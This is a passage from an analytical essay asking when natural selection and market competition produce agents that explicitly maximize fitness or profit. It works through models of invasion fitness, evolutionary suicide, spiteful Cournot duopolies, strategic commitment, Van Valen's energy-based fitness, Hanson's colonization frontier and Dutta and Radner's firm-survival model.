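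Birch accepts the proofs but not that expectation, because a population without scope or potential need not be at a stable equilibrium. Suppose every animal has one copy of gene A and one of gene B, and this is the best combination. The population then has neither scope nor potential. But after random mating, a quarter of the offspring have two copies of A and a quarter have two of B, so half the next generation is worse off. The sickle-cell population, by contrast, is stable, although its members differ greatly in fitness and a better trait is feasible.

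The links also do not imply that a population gets closer to anything over time. Among the lizards, each kind of male spreads when it leaves more offspring than the others, just as the links require, and the population cycles. Grafen's links assume that fitness does not depend on how common each trait is. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggest relaxing this assumption by treating the population's current make-up as part of each individual's environment. One trait is then best now, but a different one may be best a generation later.

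Birch concludes that biologists should look for the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness in particular cases, rather than for a universal principle. If a trait comes close to the best feasible one, that is evidence that suitable conditions held in its past.

### Growth when rare

*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives such a condition for the effects of rivals. It sets aside the complications of genetics by assuming that offspring resemble their parents.

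Their measure of fitness is ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of type X in environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects its life, including other members of its species. A rare newcomer has almost no effect on the environment, which depends on the established type, and its growth rate there is called its invasion fitness. A newcomer can spread if this value is positive, though bad luck may still wipe it out while it is rare, and it dies out if the value is negative. The established type has a value of zero because its population neither vanishes nor grows without limit. The measure therefore works in crowded populations, which Pence and Ramsey had to exclude from their formula.

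Metz and colleagues then ask when selection maximizes a score ψ(X) that depends only on the type. They require that, whatever set of types is available, selection ends with the one that has the highest score. They prove that such a score exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign(ψ(X) + φ(E))

for every environment E that an established type can produce. Only the sign matters, that is, whether the type grows, shrinks or stays the same. We can read φ(E) as the quality of the environment. A type grows if its score is high enough to make up for poor conditions, and every type has to agree on which conditions are poorer.

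When the condition holds, selection also minimizes φ. Each successful newcomer creates an environment in which its predecessor cannot survive. If types compete for one scarce food, for example, the type that can live on the least wins and leaves the least uneaten. Metz and colleagues call this a *Verelendung* principle, from the German word for impoverishment.

Metz and Geritz (2016) describe an equivalent test in *Frequency dependence 3.0* that does not require finding the score. Of any two types that are not evenly matched, exactly one must be able to invade the other, and no types may invade one another in a circle, as the lizards do. The prisoner's dilemma passes this test if crowding cuts everybody's offspring by the same proportion. Selection then maximizes the readiness to defect, which lowers the number of offspring an animal would leave without crowding.

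### How crowding decides which type is fitter

Even when selection maximizes a score, which score it maximizes can depend on how the environment acts. Let type A be the early breeder from the discussion of growth rates (two offspring at age one) and type B the late breeder (three at age two). A has the higher growth rate, but B produces more offspring over its lifetime.

Suppose A is established, and crowding kills only newborns. The population stops growing when half the newborns survive, because each parent then has 0.5 × 2 = 1 surviving offspring. A rare B in this population has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 surviving offspring, so B invades.

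Now suppose crowding lowers survival equally in every year of life. A's population settles where half of all animals survive each year. But B's young must survive two years before they breed, and only a quarter do. B's output is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it dies out.

The results are consistent if B is established instead.

| How crowding acts | A rare B among A's leaves | A rare A among B's leaves | Winner |
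|---|---|---|---|
| Kills newborns only | 1.5 | 0.67 | B |
| Lowers survival equally every year | 0.75 | 1.15 | A |

Both kinds of crowding satisfy Metz and colleagues' condition. If crowding kills only newborns, ψ is the logarithm of lifetime output and φ is the logarithm of newborn survival. If it acts equally in every year, ψ is the growth rate without crowding and φ is the logarithm of yearly survival. So selection maximizes lifetime output in the first case and the growth rate without crowding in the second. Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, had found that the quantity to maximize depends on how crowding acts.

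Selection can also maximize a quantity other than these two. Metz and colleagues consider animals that can evolve to mature later and then breed faster. If crowding raises the death rate of juveniles, selection maximizes the logarithm of an adult's expected number of offspring, divided by its age at maturity.

With a small change to the example, A and B can no longer be ranked. Suppose A's crowd out newborns, perhaps by eating the food that newborns need, while B's lower everybody's survival in every year. A rare B among A's then leaves 1.5 offspring, and a rare A among B's leaves 1.15. Each can invade the other, so they coexist. If we swap the effects, the figures are 0.75 and 0.67, so neither can invade, and whichever is established first stays. No score for A and B could predict these outcomes, because the environment now varies in two ways and which conditions are worse depends on the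 type.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) conclude in a later version of their paper that pure optimization works only when feedback through the environment is "of a particularly simple kind". Dieckmann and Ferrière expect real environments to vary in many ways at once, so that optimization "will almost never apply to natural systems". Metz and Geritz agree that exact optimization is the exception in realistic models, but they show that in some models selection still ends near the maximum of an approximate score. A maximizer could therefore sometimes use a fixed score as a rule of thumb, if it first checked how its environment responded.

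### A best response without a fixed objective

In any of these populations, a maximizer that could choose when to breed would find out what the others were doing and how crowding acted, then choose the age that left the most surviving offspring. That choice would be a best response to its present rivals. But the rules "breed early", "maximize lifetime output" and "maximize the growth rate" would each be right in one population and wrong in another.

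A defender of the fixed objective can reply that all these choices follow from a single instruction, to grow when rare in whatever environment arises. The instruction is short and abstract, and it stays the same as E changes. Metz and colleagues themselves write of "one master fitness concept". At least for rare types in large populations, invasion fitness gives Hanson the short description that Brandon's formula could not supply.

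However, as with Pence and Ramsey's formula, all populations that have stopped growing get the same score under the instruction, so an agent following it would have no reason to prefer a stable population of cooperators to one of defectors. An agent that wanted as many descendants as possible might strongly prefer the cooperators if cooperation allowed a larger population.

The agent could instead switch to a rare variant of itself whenever that variant would do better. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to defection. Among the lizards, it leads the agent back to its original strategy after three switches. *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch, 2019) distinguishes between using fitness to predict which genes will spread and using it to judge whether a trait is an improvement. Invasion fitness correctly predicts each of the three switches, but if all three were improvements,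 the agent should be better off at the end than it was at the start, and it has only returned to the same strategy.

The instruction also assumes that the agent is too rare to affect its environment. Once its copies are numerous, they shape the environment they live in, and its earlier calculation no longer applies. Dieckmann and Ferrière similarly point out that a type no rare variant can invade is usually the best choice only in the environment it creates, so we cannot find it by looking for the best choice in some standard environment. An agent planning for when it is common has to forecast how its rivals and its own copies will change the environment, and then decide which possible result it wants.

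### Selection into extinction

The difference matters most when a type that grows while rare cannot survive once it is common. Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma left one offspring each, just enough to replace themselves. If they left 0.9 instead, defectors would still displace cooperators, but a population of defectors would shrink by 10 per cent each generation.

J. B. S. Haldane described a similar process in 1932. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and shades them, so selection favours height. But taller trees put more of their energy into wood and less into seeds. As the whole forest grows taller, no tree gains more light than before and all of them produce fewer seeds, which would end in extinction if this continued.

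Dieckmann and Ferrière work through a model in which selection leads to sudden extinction. Individuals with more of some trait, such as body size, suffer less from competition, so selection always favours an increase. But the environment can support the most individuals at an intermediate body size. Births also become rarer when the population is small, as they would if mates were hard to find. With the numbers they use, the population would settle at about 1,340 if every individual had that intermediate body size. Competition pushes body size past it, and the population shrinks. Once the population has fallen to about 160, a slight further increase in body size makes deaths exceed births at any population size, and the population dies out.

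Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. In models where competition weakens as numbers fall, it can happen only if the population collapses abruptly at some threshold. If the population dwindled gradually towards zero, the last members would hardly compete, and selection would start to favour traits that increased their numbers again.

Selection also leads to population collapse in other models. In one, altruists need one another's help to survive, but individuals that help slightly less keep spreading until there is too little help to sustain anyone. In another, fishing removes a constant weight of fish each year. Selection favours fish that mature younger and smaller, and eventually the stock collapses.

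Extinction can threaten even where selection maximizes a simple score. Dieckmann and Ferrière consider a population that follows

N_next = R × N × e^(−αN)

where N is the number of individuals, R is the number of offspring each leaves without crowding and α is the strength of crowding. Selection maximizes R, which also raises the average population size. But a high R makes the population overshoot. If α is 0.001, a type with an R of 5 settles at about 1,600. A type with an R of 20 averages about 3,000, but a peak of 7,400 would be followed by a crash to fewer than 100. A few deaths by bad luck could then finish it off.

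These results come from models, so they show that selection can destroy a population but not how often this happens. Dieckmann and Ferrière argue that the results don't depend on contrived assumptions, because they find them in a range of settings, including a model with sexual reproduction.

An agent that followed the instruction to grow when rare would approve every step towards the threshold. An agent that wanted its line to persist would want to stop, but if it kept only its own offspring small, larger rivals would displace them before dying out themselves. To survive, it would have to restrain its rivals as well.

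## Market share and the cost of being a known maximizer

An agent can get ahead of its rivals by doing better itself or by making them do worse. Its absolute success is the amount it gains, such as offspring or profit, and its relative success is how that amount compares with what others gain. If the agent is too small to affect anyone else, whatever raises its total also raises its share, so the same acts maximize both. When it has few rivals and its choices affect them, maximizing its share can require different acts from maximizing its total.

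### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms are the only sellers of a product, and each decides how many units to make. The more they make between them, the lower the price, so that the price minus the cost of making a unit equals 90 minus total output. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. If a firm makes x units and its rival makes y, the firm's profit is

x × (90 − x − y)

For a given y, this is highest when x = (90 − y)/2. If both firms maximize profit, each makes 30 units, because 30 is the best reply to 30. Each unit then earns 30, so each firm earns 900.

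Now suppose that a firm wants only to be as far ahead of its rival as possible. Its lead is the difference between the two profits:

(x − y) × (90 − x − y) = (90x − x²) − (90y − y²)

The firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest when x = 45, so it makes 45 units whatever its rival does. Its lead is then (45 − y)², which is never negative. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, call such a strategy unbeatable and prove that no other output has this property.

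A profit maximizer that expects its rival to make 45 units will make 22.5 units itself. Each unit then earns a profit of 22.5, so the rival, which wants the lead, earns 1,012.5 and the profit maximizer earns 506.25. But if both firms want the lead, they make 90 units in total, the price falls to cost, and neither earns a profit.

Amir and colleagues imagine a company that owns both plants and offers a fixed bonus to the manager whose plant makes more profit. The company hopes to encourage profit cheaply, but each manager makes 45 units and the company earns nothing. The bonus does less damage if the plants make different products. If an extra unit of one product lowers the other's price only half as much as its own, the managers still make 45 units each, but each plant earns 1,012.5. Two profit maximizers would each make 36 units and earn 1,296. If neither product affects the other's price,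 managers make 45 units each and each plant earns 2,025, whether they maximize profit or try to win the bonus.

Relative success can also mean a larger share of the profits instead of a larger lead over a rival. As long as the price is above cost, a firm's share of the profits equals its share of the output. Against a rival that always makes 30 units, a firm that wanted the largest share would make just under 60. It would get almost two thirds of the profits, but total profits would be close to zero.

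### Hurting a rival more than oneself

Milton Friedman argued that economists may assume that firms maximize profit, because competition drives out those that do not. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this argument can fail when firms have market power. A firm may engage in what Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour, which reduces its own profit, and so its own chance of survival, but reduces its rivals' chances even more.

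In the duopoly, suppose both firms are making 30 units and one raises its output to 45 before its rival can react. Its own profit falls from 900 to 675, and its rival's falls from 900 to 450. If the firm that earns less goes out of business, the spiteful firm survives.

Spite gives less of an advantage in a larger population. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can do better when everybody else follows it. They originally applied the idea to infinite populations, and *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to finite ones. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) uses Schaffer's condition, which compares a newcomer's payoff with the average payoff of everybody else. Harming a rival lowers that average, but only slightly if most of the others are elsewhere and unharmed.

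Suppose N firms compete in pairs, each pair in a separate market like the one above, and firms everywhere copy whatever earns more. By Ireland's formula, the stable output of each firm is

90 / (2 + (N − 2)/(N − 1))

| Firms in the population | Stable output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 759 |
| 10 | 31.15 | 863 |
| Very many | 30 | 900 |

With four firms, a jump from 30 units to 45 would no longer put the spiteful firm ahead of the others' average. It would earn 675, while the other three would average 750, because two of them are in a different market and still earn 900 each. A smaller increase, to 33.75 units, would put it ahead.

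Adding firms has this effect only if they sell in other markets. If they all sell in the same market, extra output harms every rival, and the stable price equals cost however many firms there are. Spite is also possible in a huge economy. Ireland points out that firms that can observe only a few others compare themselves with a small population.

Ireland finds similar behaviour in contests where everybody pays and the highest spender wins, as in some races for patents. If only two contestants exist, the stable strategy has them together spend, on average, twice the value of the prize. If 100 exist, the contestants for each prize together spend about 1 per cent more than it is worth.

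Firms may be reluctant to copy a bankrupt firm's methods, which is one limit on spite. Ireland therefore also considers a rule under which nobody copies a newcomer that loses money. Suppose each firm in a lone duopoly has fixed costs of 450 a year. If both made 45 units, each would lose 450. Under Ireland's rule, they can settle at about 39.3 units each, where they just break even.

How much a fitness maximizer should produce in such a market depends on how selection works there, which Hanson's phrase "relative to rivals" does not specify. If the firm that earns less disappears, the fitness maximizer should make 45 units. If the economy is very large and each firm's profit determines how many branches it opens, the fitness maximizer should make about as many units as a profit maximizer would.

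### Copying the most successful firm

Firms can reach the spiteful outcome without wanting to beat their rivals. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) models firms that usually copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all choose the output at which price equals cost.

*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) explains why. All the firms in a market face the same price, so whenever the price is above cost, the firm that makes the most units earns the most. Suppose both firms in the duopoly make 30 units and one tries 31. It earns 899, less than before, but its rival earns only 870 and copies it. Both then earn 868. If one tries 32, it earns 864 to the other's 837, and the rival copies it again. This continues until each firm makes 45 units, because any firm that makes more than that loses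 more money than its rival.

The theory is fragile. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs, and firms can change output in small enough steps, imitation no longer settles at the competitive output. The lower-cost firm can move slightly away from that output and still earn the most, so the others copy it without realizing that its extra profit comes from its lower costs. In the long run, the firms spend some time all producing the same amount, at every level of output available to them.

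People in the laboratory did not behave this way. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play a similar game in groups of three for 60 rounds, showing them after each round what the others had chosen and earned. Profit maximizers would have made 30 units each, and at 40 units each, price would have equalled cost. Students in ordinary groups averaged 34.1 units. In groups where one player secretly received a bonus of 50 points every round, they averaged 34.7, not a significant difference. The most common choice in both was 40 units, and profits were about 40 per cent below those of profit maximizers.

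Sixty rounds may be too few to see where such behaviour leads. In a 1,200-round experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, the fierce competition was temporary and output fell.

### Why a visible goal matters

In the duopoly, the firm that maximizes its lead rather than its profit earns 1,012.5 against a profit maximizer, more than the 900 each that two profit maximizers earn. It earns more because its rival expects it to produce 45 units and produces less in response.

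In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to study such cases. Agents choose the actions that best serve their goals, but selection acts on those goals according to their actual payoffs. An agent may want revenge or fairness, for example, but only its profit or number of offspring affects whether that goal spreads.

*An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) applies the approach to retaliation. Retaliating does not undo the original harm, so an agent that cares only about payoffs has no reason to do it if it lowers its own payoff and nobody will remember it. Güth shows that agents with an urge to retaliate can still be more successful. Suppose the two firms agree to make 22.5 units each, earning 1,012.5 apiece. A firm that cheats by making 33.75 units earns about 1,139 and leaves the other with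 759. If the firm knows that its rival will respond to cheating by flooding the market, even at a loss, it is not worth cheating for the extra 127.

This argument assumes a very large population of firms, so spite in a small population plays no part in it. The firms meet in random pairs, can see each other's goals, and multiply according to their own profits.

| Firm's goal | Profit against a profit maximizer | Profit against a firm that wants the lead |
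|---|---|---|
| Profit | 900 | 506.25 |
| Lead | 1,012.5 | 0 |

A few firms that want the lead will earn more than the profit maximizers around them, so they will spread until they meet each other often enough to lose that advantage. The two types earn the same, about 828 on average, when two firms in 11 want the lead. By then, selection has left even the profit maximizers worse off than they were at the start.

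Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a much more general result for games in which agents can vary their actions continuously and observe each other's goals. In almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's goal, some amount of the distortion, positive or negative, raises the agent's true payoff. For example, if the distortion is caring about a rival's payoff, a little altruism helps in some games and a little spite in others. The population therefore never settles on agents that maximize true payoffs exactly.

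The proof compares two effects of slightly distorting an agent's goal. The agent acts slightly differently from a payoff maximizer, which barely lowers its payoff because the mistake is small and close to the best action. Its rival also responds, and that response usually changes the agent's payoff enough to matter. Suppose one firm in the duopoly acts as though every unit earned 1 more than it really does. The firms then make about 30.67 and 29.67 units instead of 30 each. The first firm's extra output would reduce its profit by only 0.4 if its rival did not react, but the rival's cut in output raises the first firm's profit by about 10.

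Larger distortions can evolve if both sides have them. Ireland discusses a model by John Vickers in which each firm's owners choose a manager who values sales as well as profit. With the duopoly's figures, the owners of both firms do best to hire managers who value each unit at 18 more than it earns. Each firm then makes 36 units and earns 648. If one firm alone went back to a manager who valued only profit, it would earn 576, so neither has a reason to do so, although both would earn 900 if they went back together.

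Heifetz and colleagues report a similar result for firms that overestimate the return on their own output. If rivals can see this overconfidence and each firm's output affects the other's profit, selection leads to a population in which every firm is equally overconfident. These overconfident firms completely displace those that pursue their payoffs accurately.

### When the advantage shrinks

This depends on rivals responding to the firm's goal. If a rival cannot tell that the firm wants the lead, it makes 30 units as usual, and the firm earns 675 instead of 900. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge several models in which payoff maximization is stable when goals are completely hidden, including a 2007 model by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya.

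A distorted goal can raise a firm's profit even if rivals only sometimes recognize it. When firms that want the lead are rare, such a firm earns more than a profit maximizer if rivals recognize it more than two thirds of the time. A firm that overvalues each unit by only 1 loses 0.25 when its rival fails to notice and gains about 10 when its rival notices, so it earns more on average even if rivals notice one time in ten. Heifetz and colleagues also studied rivals that see each other's overconfidence with random error, and again found that selection did not eliminate overconfidence. They could not extend this result to games in general, because games with hidden information often have many equilibria and the theory does not determine which one agents will play.

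The advantage also shrinks as more firms enter the same market, because each has less influence on what the others do. In Vickers's model, the extra value that managers should put on each unit is

90 × (n − 1) / (n² + 1)

where n is the number of firms in the market. This is 18 for two firms, about 8 for ten and 0.9 for 100.

Another objection is that these models allow too few strategies. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, if a population wastes payoffs, newcomers can invade it by imitating its members when they meet them and cooperating with one another. In the duopoly, newcomers could make 36 units against established firms and earn 648, the same as everybody else, but make 22.5 units each against one another and earn 1,012.5. However, recognizing one's own kind and treating it differently is more complicated than pursuing a fixed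 goal, and the cost of learning and running such a strategy may cancel the gain.

### Binding oneself to another goal

An explicit maximizer could read these models too. If it would gain from wanting something else, it could try to make itself want that, or at least act as though it did. The idea that a decision rule can be valuable as a commitment goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to hiring a delegate. In almost every game they cover, a player does better by sending a delegate whose goals differ from its own.

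The commitment has to be hard to undo. Suppose the owners of a firm want profit but hire a manager who wants the lead, and the rival therefore makes 22.5 units. The owners would then want to overrule the manager and make only 33.75 units, which would raise their profit from 1,012.5 to about 1,139. If the rival foresees this, it has no reason to cut its output so far, and hiring the manager achieves nothing.

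If the two firms compete every year, a patient firm might manage without a commitment. It could make 45 units each year until its rival adapted. If the rival took one year to cut its output from 30 to 22.5, the firm would give up 225 in that year and gain 112.5 in every later one, so it would break even after two more years. It would not have to change its goal or reveal it. But a rival that knew the firm wanted only profit might keep making 30 units and wait for the firm to go back to 30 as well. Waiting would cost the rival only about 56 a year, while holding out would cost the firm 225 a year.

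An agent that commits itself is still an explicit fitness maximizer if it keeps its goal. A firm that signs a contract to deliver 45 units has limited its actions, but it will still look for the best use of its remaining choices. Owners who hire a manager also keep their goal, even though the manager who chooses the output doesn't share it. But an agent that rewrites its own goal is no longer an explicit maximizer, even if it did so to raise its fitness. If it later meets a rival that also wants the lead, it will still make 45 units and earn nothing. It could calculate that cutting its output to 22.5 units would earn 506.25, but it would only make that cut if it still wanted profit.

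A better-designed goal could include exceptions, such as producing less when the rival will not give way. Each exception makes the agent behave more like an ordinary maximizer. Rivals can also exploit these exceptions, because they have a reason to become stubborn if they know the firm will then give way.

Committing is also less attractive when everybody can do it. If the owners of both firms choose managers at the same time, each ends up with 648, as in Vickers's model, even though each owner's choice is the best reply to the other's.

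This means that the explicit maximizers Hanson predicts might deliberately produce descendants that are not explicit maximizers. Selection would favour such descendants where rivals are few and can see one another's goals. Hanson's later comparison of the conscious mind to a press secretary suggests that an agent could instead keep fitness as its real goal and sincerely profess a different one. That would help only while the professed goal determined what others could observe. If the firm professed to want the lead but made 33.75 units whenever its rival cut back, the rival would see the output and stop cutting back.

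## Resources and profit as measures of success

Firms and states often judge their success by the money or territory they control, and some biologists have proposed a similar standard for living things. If fitness is measured by control of resources, a fitness maximizer should have offspring only when they help it control more.

### Energy instead of offspring

In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), the biologist Leigh Van Valen imagines two grass seedlings, each of which sends up new shoots until it fills a field. In one field the shoots stay connected, and in the other the connections break. Counting individuals gives one plant in the first field and thousands in the second, although both seedlings have captured the same amount of sunlight. Van Valen concludes that we should measure the energy organisms control, not the number of bodies that share it.

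Van Valen equates fitness with what he calls expansive energy, the part of that energy left for growth and reproduction. An organism wastes some of the rest, locks some up in its tissues and uses some to stay alive. It may also hold some in reserve, for example as uneaten food in a territory it defends.

The evolution of warm-blooded animals shows that selection does not maximize the size of a population, but it does not show that Van Valen's measure of success is better than comparing offspring. Warm-blooded animals use energy several times as fast as cold-blooded animals of the same size, so the same food supports fewer of them, yet warm-bloodedness has evolved at least twice. Van Valen himself says that warmer individuals would have survived and reproduced better than cooler ones, so comparing their offspring would also have predicted the change.

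Energy is more useful as a measure of success where there are no offspring to compare. A termite colony and the fungus it lives with can take over more of a forest without producing anything that is clearly a new colony-fungus pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Van Valen wanted his theory to cover whole communities, and that in 1989 he redefined natural selection as "expected differential expansion" rather than expected differential reproduction.

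Frédéric Bouchard, who defends persistence as the measure of fitness, objected that the energy account has trouble explaining gains in efficiency. Suppose a community comes to live on 80 units of energy instead of 100 and leaves the other 20 to its rivals. It now controls less energy but may be better off. Van Valen's 1976 version partly answers this objection, because a community that uses less energy to maintain itself has more left for expansion. That answer fails if the community takes in less food and its efficiency only helps it survive droughts. Bouchard concluded that controlling energy and reproducing are two ways for a lineage to persist.

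Van Valen's measure also requires a decision about time. His general formula is

F = ∫ w(t) × e(t) dt

where e(t) is the expansive energy expected at time t and w(t) is the weight given to that time. He calls the weights arbitrary and says he would let them decline slowly. An agent would still have to choose how slowly.

Other biologists have tied fitness to energy differently. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, discuss the "equal fitness paradigm", which measures fitness as the energy in an organism's surviving offspring per generation and treats it as constant. Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, criticizes that paradigm. Even if the paradigm holds in biology, an agent cannot use this measure to choose between ways of life, because it is the same for all of them.

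### Having, using and reinvesting

A tree that grows into the canopy takes light from its neighbours. Van Valen counts this as a success in natural selection even if the tree never produces seeds, though he grants that other plants will control its energy after it dies. The objection that a hoarder leaves no successors is therefore serious for trees. It is less serious for a firm or an AI system, which need not age and may not need successors if it can defend its hoard indefinitely.

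The maximizer does need to know which resource to accumulate. Van Valen chose energy because organisms seek other things, which he calls surrogate resources, to get more energy. A desert plant has far more sunlight than it can use, so it competes for water, which lets it use the light. Barnacles often run out of space before food. More of one resource may therefore be worthless to an organism that lacks another.

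Another problem with money and land is that their value depends on what other people want. If a mine closes, the owner of nearby houses has as many houses as before but far less wealth. An agent told to maximize its resources needs a price for each of them, and those prices can fall even when its holdings stay the same.

Holding a resource also differs from reinvesting it. Someone who stores 100 units of grain has as much today as someone who plants 100 units. But if the planted grain yields a net 5 per cent a year, the planter will have about 13,000 units after a century. A reader replying to Hanson on his blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that a bridge may be profitable in its own time, but its builders can still lose in the long run if they cannot turn the gains into more bridges or something else useful. The reader added that rivals may change the rules before the builders can reinvest the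 gains.

### Replicators and landholders

The reader who predicted many small replicators and a few large landholders compared the replicators to workers, who become numerous by producing more workers. The reader compared the landholders to states, which become large by competing for territory, and suggested that giant future minds might have replicators living inside them, like bacteria in a gut.

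Suppose ten landholders control 99 per cent of the territory, and ten million replicators share the remaining 1 per cent. If every replicator copies itself once more, there are twice as many replicators with half as much territory each, and the landholders still control 99 per cent.

Hanson's prediction that our descendants will "value more descendants" fits the replicators, but landholders might have no descendants. If they neither die nor reproduce, selection among them can act only by making some grow and others shrink, which is the kind of expansion Van Valen had in mind. But this lasts only if landholders can keep the replicators out. If a million small agents can together overrun a large one, an agent that wants territory should also make copies of itself.

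### What an expanding frontier selects

Hanson had considered a similar contrast in a 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He imagines our descendants in a million years, spreading outward from Earth. Useful resources are concentrated in "oases", such as stars, with almost empty space between them. A colony begins when a "seed" lands at an oasis. It uses the oasis's resources to grow and then launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that everyone has it, that no central power coordinates the colonists, and that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it.

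Anyone who moves more slowly than the fastest colonists falls behind the leading edge, so after many generations the colonists there will all use nearly the fastest possible strategy. They devote few resources to luxuries, grow as quickly as they can, and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. They accept a high risk of losing any one seed, but are warier of dangers that affect a whole region.

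In Hanson's mathematical version, the value of a seed is the expected value of the successful seeds that its colony will later launch, assuming the colony chooses the best strategy. Resources therefore have value only as a means of launching seeds, and the winners of this race use them up instead of keeping them.

Colonists who fall slightly behind have reason to gamble on very fast travel, since only luck can return them to the front. If all colonists cared only about the race, the region far behind the front would hold little but wreckage and abandoned colonies. But a colony can leave a few members at an oasis with almost no loss of speed. Those who stay can develop the oasis, repel later arrivals and settle empty oases nearby. Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary", because the race selects only weakly against staying at all and hardly affects what those who stay want.

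The type that dominates the edge may own little of the territory behind it. Suppose type A makes up 90 per cent of the colonists at the edge and leaves settlers at one oasis in 100, while type B makes up 10 per cent and leaves settlers at one in five. A's settlers then hold 0.9 per cent of the oases and B's hold 2 per cent, so B begins with more than two thirds of the settled territory. Most territory is behind the edge. In a sphere, the outermost 1 per cent of the radius contains only about 3 per cent of the volume.

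An agent that wanted territory should therefore stay near the edge as long as possible while leaving settlers behind. But if B's settlers slow it down even slightly, it will eventually fall behind, and others will take all the oases farther out.

Hanson does not assume that the colonists know what they are maximizing. They might inherit fixed habits, such as launching seeds a set time after landing, which would adapt poorly to a new region. Others might want to win the race "at any cost" and calculate how to do it. Hanson thinks one or two such colonists could make behaviour at the edge close to optimal, given enough generations of competition. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

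### Do markets select profit maximizers?

Firms offer a more familiar case of competition for resources. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition drives out firms that do not maximize profit. His claim was about behaviour, and he did not think managers solve the economist's equations, any more than expert billiard players calculate angles. A manager may act out of habit or by chance, but if those actions match what a profit maximizer would have done, Friedman wrote, the business "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand".

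Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms survive by making a profit, which need not be the largest possible profit. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Nor do they need to know why they succeed. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they had planned well.

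Alchian also denied that "maximize profit" tells a manager what to do when the future is uncertain. Each option has a range of possible profits, and one may have a higher average while another has a narrower spread. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to express an organism's propensity to leave offspring as a single number.

Friedman's argument depends on profitable firms reinvesting, since a firm that pays out everything it earns does not grow. The economist Sidney Winter began examining this process in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He later built a model with Richard Nelson in which profit maximizers reinvest the most and come to dominate the market. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that this happens only because the model fixes prices and gives every firm the same technology. Nelson and Winter pointed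 out that the most profitable way of running a firm may change with market conditions. For example, a bakery with costly automatic ovens may earn more than a hand bakery while wages are high. If automatic bakeries spread and bakers lose their jobs, wages may fall until the hand bakery earns more.

Winter and Nelson also doubted that firms maximize anything, because finding the most profitable action can take more skill and calculation than a firm is capable of. In their account, firms follow decision rules they started with, so firms are much like adaptation executors.

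In 2002, Blume and Easley analyzed how changing prices affect which firms survive in a market. If the market settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it may never settle, because each shift of capital between firms changes prices and therefore which firms profit most. Inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

### Why a firm that maximizes dividends fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a more direct conflict between profit and survival. In their model, a firm starts with some cash. Its earnings vary randomly around an average, and its owner decides when to withdraw money. The firm fails when its cash runs out.

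Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all the money withdrawn from the firm, with later withdrawals discounted at the interest rate. They considered counting earnings instead, but a firm that maximized its earnings would never withdraw anything, and its investors would get no return.

An owner who maximizes profit in this sense sets a ceiling on the firm's cash and withdraws everything above it. While cash is scarce, an extra dollar left in the firm is worth more than a dollar to the owner because it lowers the risk of failure. Each further dollar reduces that risk by less, until at the ceiling a dollar left in the firm is worth the same to the owner as a dollar withdrawn.

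Given unlimited time, the firm is certain to fail because its cash has a ceiling. Each time its cash reaches the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it all up before it returns to that level. If that chance were one in 1,000, the firm's chance of surviving 10,000 such cycles would be about one in 20,000.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this, because its cash tends to keep growing. If it pays a fixed dividend of w a year, its chance of never failing is

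1 − exp(−2(m − w) × y / s)

where m is its average yearly earnings, s is their variance and y is its starting cash. The formula applies when m is greater than w.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The profit-maximizing ceiling is then about $8.4 million. A firm that starts with that much has the following options.

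| Dividend policy | Expected discounted dividends | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million | $20 million | 0 |
| $800,000 a year | $13.4 million | 57% |
| $500,000 a year | $9.4 million | 88% |
| Nothing | 0 | 98.5% |

Dutta and Radner argue that cautious firms can still attract investors because firms differ in productivity, and the least productive firm that investors need to fund sets the market return. A more productive firm can pay that return with money left over. In their example, an entrepreneur pays investors what the market requires and leaves his own share of the profit in the firm. The market forces everyone to maximize profit only if the best kind of firm can be copied instantly and without limit.

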